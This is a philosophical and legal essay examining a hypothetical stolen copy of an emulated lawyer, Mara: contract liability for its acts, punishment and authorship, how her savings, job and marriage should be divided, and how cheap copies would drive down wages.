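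However, the Ninth Circuit's *4.6 Apparent Agency*, a model instruction for American juries, includes the rule that apparent agency can never arise solely from the acts of the supposed agent. This should protect Mara from most contracts that a stolen copy signs, since she did nothing on those occasions to make its voice and signature convincing. The supplier could cite the many orders she did sign, but while those showed that she honours her own orders, they gave him no reason to think that anyone else may place them. His case would be stronger if she had told him to accept any order bearing her key, whoever sent it.

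The term "identity fraud" fits impersonation, in which someone knowingly uses another person's identity to deceive, better than it fits the actions of a good-faith copy. Such a copy doesn't intend to deceive anyone, so it isn't a fraudster, although a supplier who accepts its order is just as mistaken as if it were. The person who made the copy may still be a fraudster, since he could release a copy that tells no lies, wait for it to order valuable goods, and steal them.

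The copier might say that the copy chose to place the order. Under a California law in force since January 2026, defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system can't avoid liability by claiming that it caused the harm autonomously (Srinivasan, 2026). It is unclear whether running a stolen emulation would count as using an AI system. Still, holding the copier liable seems right for acts he could have foreseen, though not for everything the copy freely does over the next forty years, since by then it is running its own life.

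### Who should bear the loss

If the police find the copier and he has money, he should repay the supplier's 20,000 and whatever Mara spends sorting out the confusion. If he has vanished, someone less culpable has to bear the loss.

Riedl and Desai explain why the law often protects people in the supplier's position. If principals could keep the gains from their agents' deals and reject the liabilities, others would stop trusting agents, and trade through agents would almost disappear. This is a good reason to hold principals to the appearances they create, because they chose to use agents and profit from doing so, but Mara did neither. The supplier could have checked a register, if there was one, and he can spread occasional losses over all his customers, so it seems fairer for him to bear the 20,000 loss.

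Mara's carelessness or silence could change this. Under the American Law Institute's rules, a person who never presented anyone as her agent may still be liable if she carelessly caused the other party's mistake, or if she knew about it and took no reasonable steps to correct it. Suppose the supplier spent 8,000 before Mara learned of the copy and the other 12,000 in the two weeks after, when she knew it was placing orders in her name but was too embarrassed to tell anyone. She should bear the 12,000 that a warning would have saved.

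Carelessness with the state file is a less certain ground for liability. Under the South Dakota Legislature's *Ostensible authority defined*, a principal can create apparent authority through "want of ordinary care". If Mara left her file unprotected on a shared drive, a supplier might argue that this was enough. She could reply that someone who forgets to lock an office isn't telling people that whoever gets in may sign contracts. But leaving a signature stamp on the front desk comes closer to doing so, and the file is more dangerous than a stamp because it can be used to create a signatory.

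The supplier might also seek payment from the copy. Riedl and Desai note that if an agent doesn't reveal that she is acting for someone else, the other party can treat her as the buyer. By analogy, the copy might itself owe the 60,000, but that helps little if the supplier was relying on Mara's savings. The copy's own liability is more useful when it has promised work. A client who hired "Mara" to draft a lease will get the same skill from the copy, and once both know the truth, they may be happy to continue under a different name.

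Mara might sometimes want to keep a deal her copy made. Suppose the copy agreed to buy next year's computing time at a fixed price. If the law let her approve the deal afterwards, which lawyers call ratification, she could wait, then keep the deal if prices rose and disown it if they fell. That would let her speculate without risk at the seller's expense, so she should have to decide soon after she hears about the deal.

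Arbel and colleagues' larger proposal would settle many of these disputes in advance. They want the law to recognize "A-corps", companies that humans own and AIs run. Any act signed with the company's key would count as the company's own, and the company could not argue that an agent had exceeded its authority. *Why Law Needs a New Entity to Govern AI Agents* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026) explains that the company would have identifiable assets that a court could seize.

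The proposal does not address whether AIs are persons, and a digital mind would presumably want to own its company itself. If Mara traded through a company, a stolen copy with the key could bind it to contracts even if she was blameless. But she would normally risk only what she had put into the company, and she could reduce that risk further by keeping the master key outside her mind and carrying only a permission to spend 500 a day. A thief who copied her could then cost her at most 500 a day until she cancelled the permission. Suppliers would know what they could hold the company to, and she might accept an occasional small, unjust loss in return for the limit.

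### Promises and misdeeds from before the copying

In an interview for Live Science's *Uploading the Mind*, Anders Sandberg, who wrote *Ethics of brain emulations* (2014), asked whether a contract would apply to both the original and the copy if someone duplicated one of the parties.

Suppose Mara agreed before the theft to draft twelve leases for 24,000. The client can't demand twenty-four leases and doesn't owe 48,000. The simplest solution is to leave the contract with Mara, who keeps her legal history and will receive the fee.

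A promise not to do something is more difficult, because Mara can keep it while her copy does what she promised not to do. Suppose a client paid her 10,000 not to work for his main rival for a year. If such promises never bound copies, she could evade hers by sending a copy to work for the rival. But a rule that always bound copies might force a stolen copy, which received none of the 10,000, to refuse the only job it can get. The law could reasonably apply the promise to copies that Mara makes or permits, but not to those a thief makes. The client would then run a small risk that a stolen copy works for his rival, which he could allow for in the price.

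Sandberg also asked whether every copy is culpable for what the person did before the copying. Suppose Mara dishonestly overcharged a client by 5,000 the year before the theft. The client should get the money back only once, but guilt doesn't divide in the same way. The copy remembers deciding to cheat him and may have as much reason for remorse as Mara. But if the usual sentence is a year in prison, imprisoning both would double the punishment because of a theft that neither committed. Excusing all copies would also be a mistake, because a guilty mind could then copy itself, shut down the original and carry on as somebody innocent.

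### Which mind to punish

Hanson asked which copies should be punished when one of them commits a crime after the copying. Arbel and colleagues answer a similar question about AI agents by considering incentives. They imagine identical twins, Anna and Betty, and suppose that Anna gets the blame whenever either of them does wrong. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, blaming Anna won't deter Betty. If each twin is content as long as one of them gets what she wants, Anna will confess to Betty's crimes or give Betty her own assets so that no victim can claim them, so the law has to punish both twins to deter them.

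On this approach, Mara and her copy should normally count as two agents. Both may want to be a leading lawyer, but each wants to be that lawyer herself, just as someone who wants to climb Kilimanjaro isn't satisfied when a friend climbs it. If the copy commits fraud, punishing Mara would be as useless as punishing one person for the actions of another who doesn't care what happens to her.

Incentives can't be the whole answer, however. If the copy is very fond of Mara, threatening to imprison her might work very well to keep it honest, but it would amount to holding her hostage. Arbel and colleagues are concerned with controlling AI agents whether or not they matter morally. If they do matter, punishing one that took no part in a crime is unjust even when it works.

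Sometimes a court will be unable to tell whether the original or the copy acted. Arbel and colleagues mention a Brazilian case in which a DNA test could not show which of two identical twins was a child's father and neither would admit it, so the court ordered both to pay child support. Ordering both to pay is harder in Mara's case, because she may not know that she has a copy and so couldn't help the court find it. Holding both responsible would be worse in a criminal case, because the court would knowingly punish an innocent person.

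### Sharing responsibility and reputation

Bostrom and Shulman suggest that related digital minds might share responsibilities and a reputation. They argue that we hold people responsible for what they did long ago, and that two instances of an AI could be more alike than a person is to her distant past self.

The comparison supports holding the copy responsible for what Mara did before the theft, since both minds come from the person who did it, just as a woman of sixty may have to answer for what she did at twenty. But nobody blames a twenty-year-old for what she will do at sixty, and the comparison doesn't support holding Mara responsible for what the copy does after the theft, since neither mind is the other's past once they separate.

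Minds can also agree to share responsibility. Hanson expects large families of similar workers to build reputations more easily, because a client who was happy with one of them knows what to expect from the others. If they trade on a common name, it is fair for all of them to suffer when one cheats, and they can choose whom to admit and watch one another for misconduct. Mara joined no such family, so if she had to answer for a stolen copy, a thief could make her liable for the acts of someone she had never met and could not control.

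Mara's reputation may suffer anyway. Suppose the copy takes a bribe a week after it starts running. A client who finds out learns something about Mara, because she and the copy had the same character a week earlier. He doesn't wrong her by becoming more cautious. But the copy may have been homeless and frightened, so the bribe shows at most what Mara might do if she were desperate. It would show much less about her if the copy had been running for ten years when it took the bribe.

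A copy that openly says it is a copy can still damage the original's reputation. Liu and colleagues describe earlier research on people who communicate through AI, which found that others sometimes let their impression of the AI shape their opinion of the person and sometimes keep the two separate. If an open copy of Mara is rude at a conference, some of the audience will probably think less of her, although everyone knows she wasn't there.

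### Who is the author of what the copy does

Mara might object to the copy's contracts and lectures even if they don't harm her reputation. In *Deepfakes at Face Value*, Kirkpatrick (2026) argues that people have a fundamental interest in authorship, or "being the sole origin of the actions and performances attributed to our identity". A deepfake, a realistic synthetic image or recording of a person, can violate this interest even if it is accurate or nobody else sees it.

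Kirkpatrick supports this with the case of a forged cheque. One man owes another £50 and intends to pay. Before he can, his creditor steals his chequebook, forges his signature and pays himself £50. The creditor has received only what he was due, but has still wronged the debtor by making a decision that was the debtor's to make.

The argument applies easily to impersonation. Suppose the copier makes the copy sign a lease that Mara was going to sign the next morning, on the same terms. She is no worse off, but he has decided for her that she would sign. She could have changed her mind overnight, and even if she would not have, the decision was still hers to make. People who think an act wrongs someone only if it harms them may not be persuaded. Kirkpatrick concedes that intuitions reach a stalemate over whether a deepfake seen only by its maker wrongs the person it depicts, and aims to explain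 the wrong to those who already think there is one.

Kirkpatrick allows some uses of a person's likeness without consent. A painter who works from a photograph interprets the sitter through the painter's own skill. A deepfake program instead uses data from the person's face or voice as raw material for a performance the person never gave. Labeling the result as fake may prevent deception, but it doesn't excuse making it, just as admitting to a forgery doesn't make it permissible.

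A good-faith or open copy fits neither description, because when it gives a lecture, it is saying what it thinks. It isn't portraying Mara, and the copier isn't performing through it. Unlike a deepfake, it sincerely holds views of its own, which it remembers forming over Mara's life. It therefore has an interest in authorship too. If people credited all its later work to Mara, or required her approval for everything it said in a voice like hers, they would deny it what Kirkpatrick wants to protect.

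The two interests are compatible if authorship gives each woman control over what people attribute to her, but not over everyone who shares her face and character. The copier still wrongs Mara by using her state to make another speaker, even if the copy is labeled. But when the copy speaks, the audience needs the label to know whose words they are hearing. A copy acting in good faith isn't to blame for leaving it off. Once it learns that it is a copy, it should correct people who take it for Mara, and she should correct people who credit her with its work.

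A copy of Mara isn't entitled to speak for her just because it shares her character and knows what she thinks. Suppose a journalist asks the copy about a proposed law, and it answers as Mara without realizing that it is a copy. Mara reads the article and agrees with every word, but she may still have had a reason to keep quiet, perhaps because one of her clients supports the law. The copy has decided for her whether to comment. If it had known it was a copy, it could have given the same answer in its own name.

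## Rival claims to relationships, roles and possessions

A copy that learns it is a copy can stop using Mara's name, but it will still want the life it remembers. Suppose the intruder releases the copy and it goes home because it has nowhere else to go, and finds Mara having dinner with her spouse. The copy remembers choosing the flat, getting the job and saving the 300,000.

Parfit's dying traveller also has a replica ready to take over his family life and his unfinished book. The replica has all his drafts and intentions, so the traveller admits that it can finish the book as well as he could. But he will be dead within days, so the replica won't be competing with him. Mara is still living the life her copy would take over, so everything that would make the copy a good successor makes it a serious rival.

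Hanson assumes for simplicity that the original keeps her spouse, job and possessions while the copy starts from scratch. This may be justified in his example because the lawyer agrees to the copying beforehand and can choose to give the copy some of her wealth. The lawyer has a reason to make the terms fair, since both women will continue her, and the copy will remember accepting them. Mara's copy remembers no such agreement, so Mara needs a different justification for keeping everything after a theft.

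### The copy's case

The copy has the character that Mara's spouse fell in love with and the skills that her employer hired her for. *Putting your money where your self is* (Woike, Collard and Hood, 2020) tells the story of Arnaud du Tilh, an impostor who stole Martin Guerre's name and lived with Guerre's wife and children for three years, until Guerre came back from the war and a court sentenced du Tilh to death. Unlike du Tilh, who knew he was lying, the copy believed what it said and had no part in the theft that created it, so it isn't an impostor.

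Bostrom and Shulman's principle that a being's origin doesn't affect its moral status also supports the copy, whose fear of homelessness matters as much as Mara's would. But they add that equal status doesn't require identical treatment. Parents, for example, can have special obligations to their own children without thinking that other children matter less. So nobody may dismiss the copy's needs on the grounds that a thief made it, but the principle doesn't show that the copy owns half of Mara's savings.

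It is hard to divide money between Mara and her copy according to past effort, even though past effort might seem to give the copy a better claim. If Mara deserves 300,000 for her years of work, and the copy is related to that work in the same way, the copy seems to deserve 300,000 too. Together they would deserve 600,000 for work that earned only 300,000. If each deserves only 150,000, Mara deserves less merely because the copy exists.

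*Does Division Multiply Desert?* (Pummer, 2014) raises a similar puzzle about punishment. It seems that the mere existence of another person can't affect how much punishment someone deserves, and that dividing a person can't by itself increase the amount deserved. Pummer argues that these two claims are inconsistent with the popular belief that culpable wrongdoers ought to be punished even if they have reformed and the punishment would benefit nobody. *There's No Need to Rethink Desert* replies that nobody holds this belief in the form Pummer attacks.

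Mara's clients have already paid for the work that earned her savings, so neither woman can ask them to pay again. The dispute is over who owns the money in the account. Hard work alone doesn't settle that, since an apprentice who worked just as hard doesn't own Mara's savings either.

### The original's case

Mara can appeal to the history of the money. The philosopher Robert Nozick thought that whether a person's holdings are just depends on how they got them. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick (1938—2002)* explains his best-known example, in which a million fans each pay 25 cents to watch the basketball player Wilt Chamberlain, who ends up with $250,000, far more than anyone else. Nozick says Chamberlain is entitled to it because the fans were entitled to their money and gave it freely. Mara's clients also paid her freely, and she has never given any of the money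 to the copy.

The copy can reply that it remembers being the woman the clients paid. If its claim to be that woman is as good as Mara's, the history of the money supports both their claims to it. Mara therefore needs a reason to think that she alone is that woman.

Under Nozick's closest-continuer theory, a later person is the same as an earlier one only if she continues the earlier person more closely than anyone else does, and closely enough. Her features must result from the earlier person's, so a double that arose by chance doesn't qualify. The blog post *closest continuer, closest predecessor and the quandary of overlap situations* (2010) reproduces passages from Nozick's 1981 account, including a case very like Mara's. Someone measures your body and brain and makes an exact duplicate, which has your goals and seems to remember your life. Nozick says that you still exist and that the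 duplicate isn't you, because you are the closer continuer. If Mara's running process counts as her body, she is likewise the closer continuer.

But the theory leaves open how much weight a running process should have. According to Woike and colleagues, Nozick thought that people's own views of themselves help determine what makes a continuer close. An emulation that never leaves its machine might give its running process great weight. One that travels every day by sending its state elsewhere and deleting the old process might give it none, and then an exact copy would be as close a continuer as the original process.

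If two continuers tie, neither is the earlier person, who no longer exists. This would be absurd as a rule for property, because an intruder could make the traveller's savings ownerless and her spouse a widower by running a fresh copy of her, even though she is still sitting at her desk.

If the intruder runs Mara's file five years after the theft, the copy wakes up more like the Mara of that night than Mara is, because she has had five years to change. Nozick considers several ways to trace a person through time. One is to always look for the closest continuer of the person at the starting point, but then Mara's identity could pass to the copy when it wakes. Another is to look at each moment for the closest continuer of the person a moment earlier. Mara then remains herself, since nobody else continues yesterday's Mara so closely. This second method gives the more sensible answer, and it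 means a copy can tie with Mara only if it starts before she has had time to change.

A court could leave the account in Mara's name without deciding any of this. It could hold that owners keep their property until they give it away, spend it or forfeit it, and that a stranger can't end their ownership by running a copy of them. That rule is a convention, though, and the copy may fairly ask why the law should adopt it rather than a rule that gives the copy a share.

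### Sharing the savings

Many people might think an equal split is fairer. In one of Woike and colleagues' experiments, 704 Americans imagined that a hyperspace accident would turn them into two people. Each of their main attributes, such as their memories or their body, would go to one of the two, and the other would get that attribute from a random person. Participants then divided $100,000 of insurance money between the two. They most often split it equally, though on average they gave more to a person who had their memories or personality.

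In a second experiment, 821 people had to choose which of the two should receive an indivisible inheritance. Having the original memories multiplied the odds of being chosen by about 9.5, compared with 3.7 for the personality and 1.6 for the body. Having the original possessions made no significant difference.

Mara's copy would do well by these standards, since it has all her memories and her whole personality, but so would Mara. The experiments also differ from her case in a way that matters for ownership. Both imaginary people emerged from the same accident, and neither had owned the insurance money before. Their situation is closer to a transmission fault that sends a travelling mind to two addresses after its old process has stopped, whereas Mara's process kept running. After such a fault, neither arrival would have a better claim to the traveller's savings, and splitting them equally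 seems right.

Equal sharing would also reward theft. If Mara had to split the 300,000 equally with her copies, one copy would leave her with 150,000, and nine would leave her with 30,000. A thief who controlled the nine copies would control the other 270,000. He could also make money without running any copies, by threatening to run nine unless Mara paid him 100,000. She would be better off paying if she could trust him to delete the file.

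Bostrom and Shulman make a similar argument about political power. They suggest that the law might limit the power of copies made by illegal mass replication, to reduce the incentive to make them and the damage they do. Without such a limit, someone could gain a thousand votes by making a thousand copies.

The argument also applies to property, but single copies matter more there. One illegal copy hardly matters in a large electorate, whereas the first copy costs Mara 150,000 of her savings and the ninth only another 3,333. A rule to protect savings would therefore have to cover single copies as well as mass copying.

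The other change protects the copy. Unlike a vote, a computer to run on is something a digital mind can't live without, and someone has to pay for it. Deterring thieves is a reason to deny the copy a share of Mara's money, but it doesn't justify barring the copy from owning anything at all. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* points out that digital people will have no legally protected rights by default, so the copy might need a new law to keep what it earns. Leaving it penniless could even encourage some thieves, because a copy with no money and nowhere to go is easier to exploit.

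In his Live Science interview, Sandberg asked whether copies would start with equal shares of the original's property and, if so, what would happen with inactive backups. If backups counted, Mara would lose half her savings by making one as a precaution. If they counted only once they were running, no division would be final, and few banks would offer Mara or her copy a mortgage. The two might have 150,000 each when somebody runs a second file, and each would then have to give up 50,000.

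Some possessions can be duplicated instead of divided. Mara can give the copy duplicates of her letters and wedding photographs with little effort or expense, and refusing would be unkind because they record its past too. If the couple own a painting, only one household can hang it, and Mara may keep it. But she might reasonably let the copy have some small thing that matters more to it than to her.

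### One job and one unfinished book

Mara already holds the only contract lawyer job her employer has. She and her duplicate could each work half the week if they and the employer agreed, but the employer may not want two part-time lawyers, and Mara may need the full salary. The employer also shouldn't treat them as two applicants and pick the better one, since Mara has done nothing to lose the job.

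Suppose Mara takes six months' leave, and the copy, believing it is Mara back from a short break, does her work while she is away. The copy should be paid for those months, but the job is still Mara's when she returns.

Unfinished projects are harder to settle, because nobody needs permission to want to finish one. Parfit notes that if he divided while he most wanted to write a certain book, both resulting people would want to write it, though it would be pointless for both to do so. Suppose Mara is halfway through a textbook on leases. The drafts are hers, but the copy knows how the remaining chapters should go. The copy can be content for Mara to finish the book if it mainly wants the book to exist, but if it wants to be the author, it will be disappointed unless she accepts a co-author or takes up something else. This is a practical form of what Unger called the loss of focus.

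If Mara dies, the copy might be the best person to finish the textbook or take over her clients, much as Parfit's replica was, but that wouldn't make it Mara. Nozick discusses a man who lives on for a time after surgeons transplant half of his brain into another body. He thinks the person in the new body could be the original if the overlap lasts a minute, but not if it lasts three years. If Mara dies ten years after the theft, the copy can apply for her job as a well-qualified candidate, but it can't reclaim the job as Mara.

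### What love attaches to

Sandberg also asked what would happen to marriages. A simple legal answer would be to treat the marriage as part of Mara's legal history, so that she stays married and the copy is single. But that wouldn't settle how her spouse should feel about a second woman who remembers the wedding.

Parfit assumes that the woman he loves would love both people who resulted from his division, but she couldn't give both the undivided attention that she and Parfit now give each other. He also imagines someone who wants only one companion, so the two resulting people have to compete. A court can't settle this as it might settle a dispute over money, because a spouse isn't an asset. Mara had no right to her spouse's love before the theft, and neither she nor her duplicate has one now. They can claim only honesty and whatever the spouse has promised them.

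How the spouse ought to see the copy depends partly on what love is a response to. If it is a response to qualities such as Mara's humour and patience, the spouse has as much reason to love the copy as to love her, because the copy has the same qualities. But someone who loved Mara only for these qualities would also have a reason to leave her for a stranger who was a little funnier and more patient, and most people would doubt that this person had loved her. The spouse may have fallen in love with Mara for her qualities but stay with her for some other reason.

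If love instead attaches to a shared history, a funnier stranger doesn't threaten it. Voinea and colleagues think that relationships can be irreplaceable because of joint projects, intertwined histories or the ways people depend on each other. This view rules out a chatbot as a substitute, but it doesn't as easily rule out a full copy. Mara's copy remembers the honeymoon as its own experience, and if it continues the woman who went on that honeymoon as fully as Mara does, it can say that it shared the honeymoon too.

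On the historical view, the spouse's reason to stay with Mara grows stronger the longer the copy is away. A copy that comes home the morning after the theft has missed one night, while one that comes home after five years has missed a house move, the death of the spouse's father and many ordinary evenings.

An old copy might still be tempting. Suppose Mara had an affair two years after the theft, and she and her spouse have only just repaired their marriage. The copy never had the affair and is as devoted as Mara used to be, so the spouse may have good reason to prefer it if a partner's qualities are what matter. If shared history matters, that history now includes the affair and the slow reconciliation, which can be reasons to leave Mara as well as reasons to stay.

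Barrette (2008), in *The Rationality of Self-Revolutions*, describes a distinction of Nozick's that suggests another way to approach the choice. People sometimes value things by how closely they match an ideal, and sometimes start with what actually exists and ask how much they care about it. A spouse whose ideal is marriage to the one and only Mara may feel that the copy has spoiled it, whichever woman stays. A spouse who starts with the two actual women may find that the marriage is much as it was, and that the copy is someone new to care about, perhaps in a different way.

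The spouse may stay with Mara, leave her for the copy, leave both, or live with both if everyone agrees. If the spouse leaves Mara for the copy, she loses as much as if the spouse had left her for a stranger, and the spouse may have broken a promise to her. But if the copy came home while Mara was away and spent the night with the spouse, and neither of them knew it was a copy, they didn't betray her.

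The copy's love for the spouse is as real as Mara's. If the spouse stays with Mara, the copy will grieve for someone who is alive and living with another woman. The spouse has no duty to be married to the copy but owes it at least a truthful conversation.

Both women can more easily share other relationships. Eve can be friends with both. If Mara had a seven-year-old daughter, the girl could know both women, and her needs should count for more than either woman's claim to be her mother. A court shouldn't remove the copy from the girl's life just for simplicity, especially if the girl has become attached to her.

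### Four rules compared

| Rule | Savings | Job and marriage | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original keeps everything | Mara has 300,000 and the copy has nothing | Mara keeps both unless her employer or spouse ends them | An innocent copy may be destitute |
| Equal split | Each has 150,000 | The women can share the job only if the employer agrees, and nobody can divide a spouse | Thieves can profit by making copies |
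| Third parties choose | A court or trustee decides | The employer and the spouse decide | Mara may lose things she did nothing to forfeit |
| The copier compensates both | Mara keeps 300,000, and the copier pays her costs and supports the copy | Money can't replace either | The copier may be poor or missing |

No single rule suits everything in dispute. Mara's spouse and friends should decide whom to love or befriend, because they are choosing how to live their own lives. They should not decide who owns the savings, since Mara could lose them just because people liked her copy more. Equal splitting suits an accident that leaves no original, but after a theft, Mara would lose a share of what she had because of the thief's decision.

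The best arrangement is probably for Mara to keep her savings and job, for the spouse to decide about the marriage, and for whoever copied her to pay for the copy's new start. Hanson's assumption then seems fair to both women. He also suggests that a copy could borrow the money for its own hardware and still find life worth living, but his copy would remember agreeing to that debt. Mara's copy shouldn't have to start out in debt for hardware it needs only because of someone else's crime.

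It is hard to say how much the copier owes the copy. The usual comparison with what would have happened otherwise doesn't help, because the copy wouldn't exist without the theft. A better starting point is Bostrom and Shulman's view that whoever causes a particular AI to exist must consider its welfare, if it has moral status. On that view, the copier's debt resembles a parent's duty of support. It might come to 50,000 for a machine and a year's expenses, plus something for the distress of waking into a life that belongs to somebody else. The copier should also pay whatever Mara spends on lawyers.

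If whoever made the copy has disappeared, other minds could share the cost of supporting it through an insurance fund. If a community of 10,000 minds had to support two stolen copies a year at 50,000 each, the annual cost would be 100,000, or 10 per mind. To stop thieves from making copies just to collect the money, the fund could instead give each copy computing time that it can't sell or give away.

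## Competition from copies for work

A stolen copy of Mara would have her training as a contract lawyer and would probably want to practise law, even if free computing time kept it running. Even if Mara kept her job, her pay would depend on what other lawyers charge, including the copy. In his 1994 essay, Hanson argued that copying could greatly reduce pay even without theft.

### How one willing lawyer can displace the rest

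Hanson considers a contract lawyer who accepts an offer to copy her if the copy would find its life worth living, and who doesn't otherwise mind whether more minds like her exist. Her answer then depends on what the copy could earn, so she will keep accepting offers as long as lawyers earn more than some minimum. Each copy adds a lawyer to the market and lowers what lawyers can charge, until their pay falls to that minimum.

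Suppose 100 lawyers each earn 220 a day. Ninety-nine of them would refuse to make a copy that earned less than 150, but one, Ines, would accept any wage that covered the copy's costs of about 20. Once pay falls to 150, the others stop making copies, but Ines continues until pay settles a little above 20. Lower prices attract more clients, so 1,000 lawyers may then have work, nearly all of them copies of Ines. The lawyers she displaces may be just as good at the job, but they lose their work because they won't do it, or let copies do it, for so little.

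If Ines were the only lawyer like this, she might limit how many copies she made to protect her own pay. Hanson's argument therefore depends on there being several such lawyers, too many to agree to keep prices high. A commenter on Hanson's blog, Overcoming Bias, argues that anyone who earns more than their computing costs will lose the work to a similar mind, perhaps their own copy, who charges one cent less. Hanson thinks a family of copies might control prices by deciding centrally how many copies to make, but outsiders could still undercut the family, including a pirate who had stolen one of its members.

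Hanson also mentions some limits on competition from copies. Copies of one mind think alike, which is a disadvantage in creative trades, though perhaps not in contract law, and new workers need time to learn each job.

### What Mara has to charge

Hanson later stated the result as a formula, in io9's *What will life be like when digital brains outnumber humans?*:

wage = hardware cost + (training cost ÷ number of trained copies) + margin

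The margin is the extra pay needed to get two productive emulations to compete for that type of job. It is zero in the examples below.

Mara's hardware costs 20 a day. Her training cost 200,000, which she planned to recover over 1,000 working days, or 200 a day. She therefore has to charge 220 a day, but minds that share the cost of one training can charge much less.

| Who is working | Hardware per day | Training share per day | Lowest daily charge |
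|---|---|---|---|
| Mara alone | 20 | 200 | 220 |
| 10 trained copies | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| 1,000 trained copies | 20 | 0.20 | 20.20 |
| Pirated copies | 20 | 0 | 20 |

Most of the fall in price comes from the number of copies rather than from piracy. A pirate who paid nothing for training can undercut a family of 1,000 copies by only 0.20 a day per worker. But over 1,000 days, 0.20 a day for 1,000 workers adds up to 200,000, the whole cost of the training. If pirates force the price down to 20 a day, the family recovers none of that cost.

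If Mara is his only competitor, a pirate can charge 210 a day instead of 20, take her clients and keep 190 from each unpaid copy. This makes a highly trained mind that has refused all copying an especially tempting target. Hanson told io9 that high wages also attracted slavers in the past.

Before she trained, Mara had to expect a price of 220 for the training to be worthwhile. Now that she has spent the money, working for 30 is better than not working. If pirated copies appear after 400 days and bring the price down to 20, she will have recovered 80,000 of what she spent and will never recover the other 120,000.

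Learning something new would protect the original only for a while. She could spend 30,000 on learning shipping law, which the copies don't know. But as Hanson explains in the *Introduction* to *The Age of Em*, one emulation can train and then split into many copies that all benefit. A pirate could spend the same 30,000 to train one copy in shipping law and then make 1,000 copies of it, so the training would cost only 30 per copy.

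### Whether wages would fall that far

In *The Age of Em*, Hanson estimates that almost all wages will be within roughly a factor of four of the cost of hardware and utilities by the time 1,000 scanned humans are competing for jobs as emulations and engineers have found 1,000 useful ways to adjust their minds. For Mara, that means no more than about 80 a day. In a passage that Econlib quotes, Hanson assumes that enough emulations are willing to copy themselves to fill new jobs and that they have not organized to avoid competing with one another. Pay would still vary with the cost of training, but talent would earn little extra, because copying would make the most skilled workers as plentiful as any others.

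Some economic work on AI reaches similar conclusions. *We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo 2025) argues that once AI can do all valuable work, wages will converge to what the computing resources needed to do the same work could earn in their best alternative use. Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* argues that adding many AI workers lowers wages unless capital grows or technology improves by a comparable amount.

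Hardware costs may also keep falling. In Hanson's formal model in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, wages fall along with computer prices once machines do most jobs, unless the owners of capital especially value services that only humans can provide. That exception wouldn't help an emulated lawyer. If computer prices halve every two years, as in one of the model's examples, Mara's rivals will need only 5 a day after four years. A mind whose own hardware gets cheaper at the same rate can live on that, but Shulman and Bostrom (2020) warn in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* that such wages may be too low for humans and obsolete digital minds to survive on. If Mara's older design still costs 12 a day to run by then, she can't support herself at the market price.

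The bioethicist James Hughes objects in *The Hanson-Hughes Debate on "The Crack of a Future Dawn"* (2007) that governments could prevent much of this with minimum wages, limits on working hours and controls on copying. Hanson replies that keeping wages far above the cost of making uploads would stop the vast majority of them from existing, and that creating lives worth living is good. Hughes accepts that there would be fewer uploads, but holds that only people who already exist have rights.

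Hanson also argues that higher legal wages would give people more reason to evade the law, and finds it hard to imagine regulation raising pay to more than ten times its unregulated level. But ten times 20 a day is 200, nearly what Mara earned before. Even if Hanson is right, a government that could enforce such a wage might protect the income of any lawyer who still found work.

Others doubt that anyone can forecast a future society in such detail. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2016) judges that only eight of the 28 predictions in a 1900 article by the engineer John Watkins were even somewhat correct, though Hanson cites the article as an example of successful forecasting. In *Review of Robin Hanson's The Age of Em*, Sandberg also expects readers to dispute many of the book's assumptions, but thinks the economic arguments are fairly robust whatever the social details. Those arguments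 do seem to hold for a trade like Mara's, if many minds can do the work and at least a few are willing to be copied cheaply.

### Fair and unfair competition

Mara's pay could therefore fall from 220 to about 20 whether or not anyone steals her file. Mill points out in *On Liberty* that whoever succeeds in an overcrowded profession or a competitive examination benefits from other people's loss and disappointment. He thinks the losers have no legal or moral right to be spared this, because everyone is better off if people pursue their goals undeterred by such consequences. In his view, society should step in only when the winner has used "fraud or treachery, and force".

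Most ways of stealing a mind are unfair because they involve force, treachery or fraud. An intruder who breaks into Mara's computer uses something like force, a repair technician who secretly copies her commits treachery, and anyone who sells a copy's work as Mara's own commits fraud. But suppose a stranger finds her file on a shared drive that she forgot to lock, runs it, and openly advertises a copy of Mara for contract work. He hasn't broken into anything, betrayed anyone's trust or deceived anyone, so if he has treated her unfairly, it must be for some other reason.

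One could reply that he is just another rival. People often use one another's training without paying for it. Mara learnt from contracts that earlier lawyers had drafted, and she never paid them. Her former pupil drafts as she does and may charge less, and a lawyer who trained on a full scholarship paid no fees. Nobody thinks these rivals owe her the difference. She took a risk when she paid for her training, since no client had promised to repay her. Clients also gain when contracts cost 20 instead of 220, especially those who could not afford a lawyer before.

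But the pupil and the student each spent years learning, whereas the stranger got a trained lawyer for the price of copying a file. He profits from training that Mara paid for and uses it to compete with her. A lawyer with a cheaper rival can usually offer something the rival can't, such as unusual skill at spotting ambiguous clauses. Mara's copy has the same skill, so the better she was at her job, the harder it is for her to keep her clients.

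Competing with her own skill makes Mara's loss worse, but it doesn't show that anyone has wronged her. She would face the same competition from a double that engineers had made by accident. The point about investment is more persuasive, because the stranger could sell her skill only by using her mind without permission. If she has a right to decide who uses her mind, he violated it, and her lost income is part of the damage.

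Another argument, from investment, doesn't depend on such a right. Suppose every new lawyer faces a 30 per cent chance that pirates will bring her price down to 20 on her first day. To recover 200,000 on average, she would have to charge about 306 a day if the pirates stayed away. Clients would pay more, or fewer people would train. Mill defends competition by appealing to the general interest, so he could add piracy to the list of forbidden methods for the same reason.

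This argument supports only limited protection, like a copyright that expires. Once lawyers have earned high pay for long enough to make training worthwhile, it gives Mara no claim to keep earning it. If the state trained every lawyer for free, the argument would give her little or no claim at all, though she could still object to a stranger using her mind.

Other lawyers who charge 220 also lose up to 200 a day each because of the pirated copies. Like the musicians whose cellist was injured, they lose income because of a wrong done to someone else. They can reasonably want the authorities to stop the pirate, but only Mara can complain that he used her training.

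### Skills and trade secrets

Piracy can do more sudden damage to minds that earn their living from the intellectual property they embody, as Bostrom and Shulman imagine some groups of copies doing. Suppose Ines and 199 of her copies each earn an extra 30 a day from a secret method of pricing the risks in a lease. If a pirate puts one more copy to work, that copy can take only as much business as one lawyer can handle. But if the copy publishes the method, any lawyer can use it, and the family immediately loses the full 6,000 a day.

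Bostrom and Shulman suggest that the law might have to restrict individual AIs from selling valuable intellectual property that they embody, so that it remains worth paying to train them. If the AI is a digital mind, the restriction should be narrow enough that it can still earn a living. For example, the law could bar a copy whose only trade is law from selling the family's secret method, but should still let it sell its legal skill.

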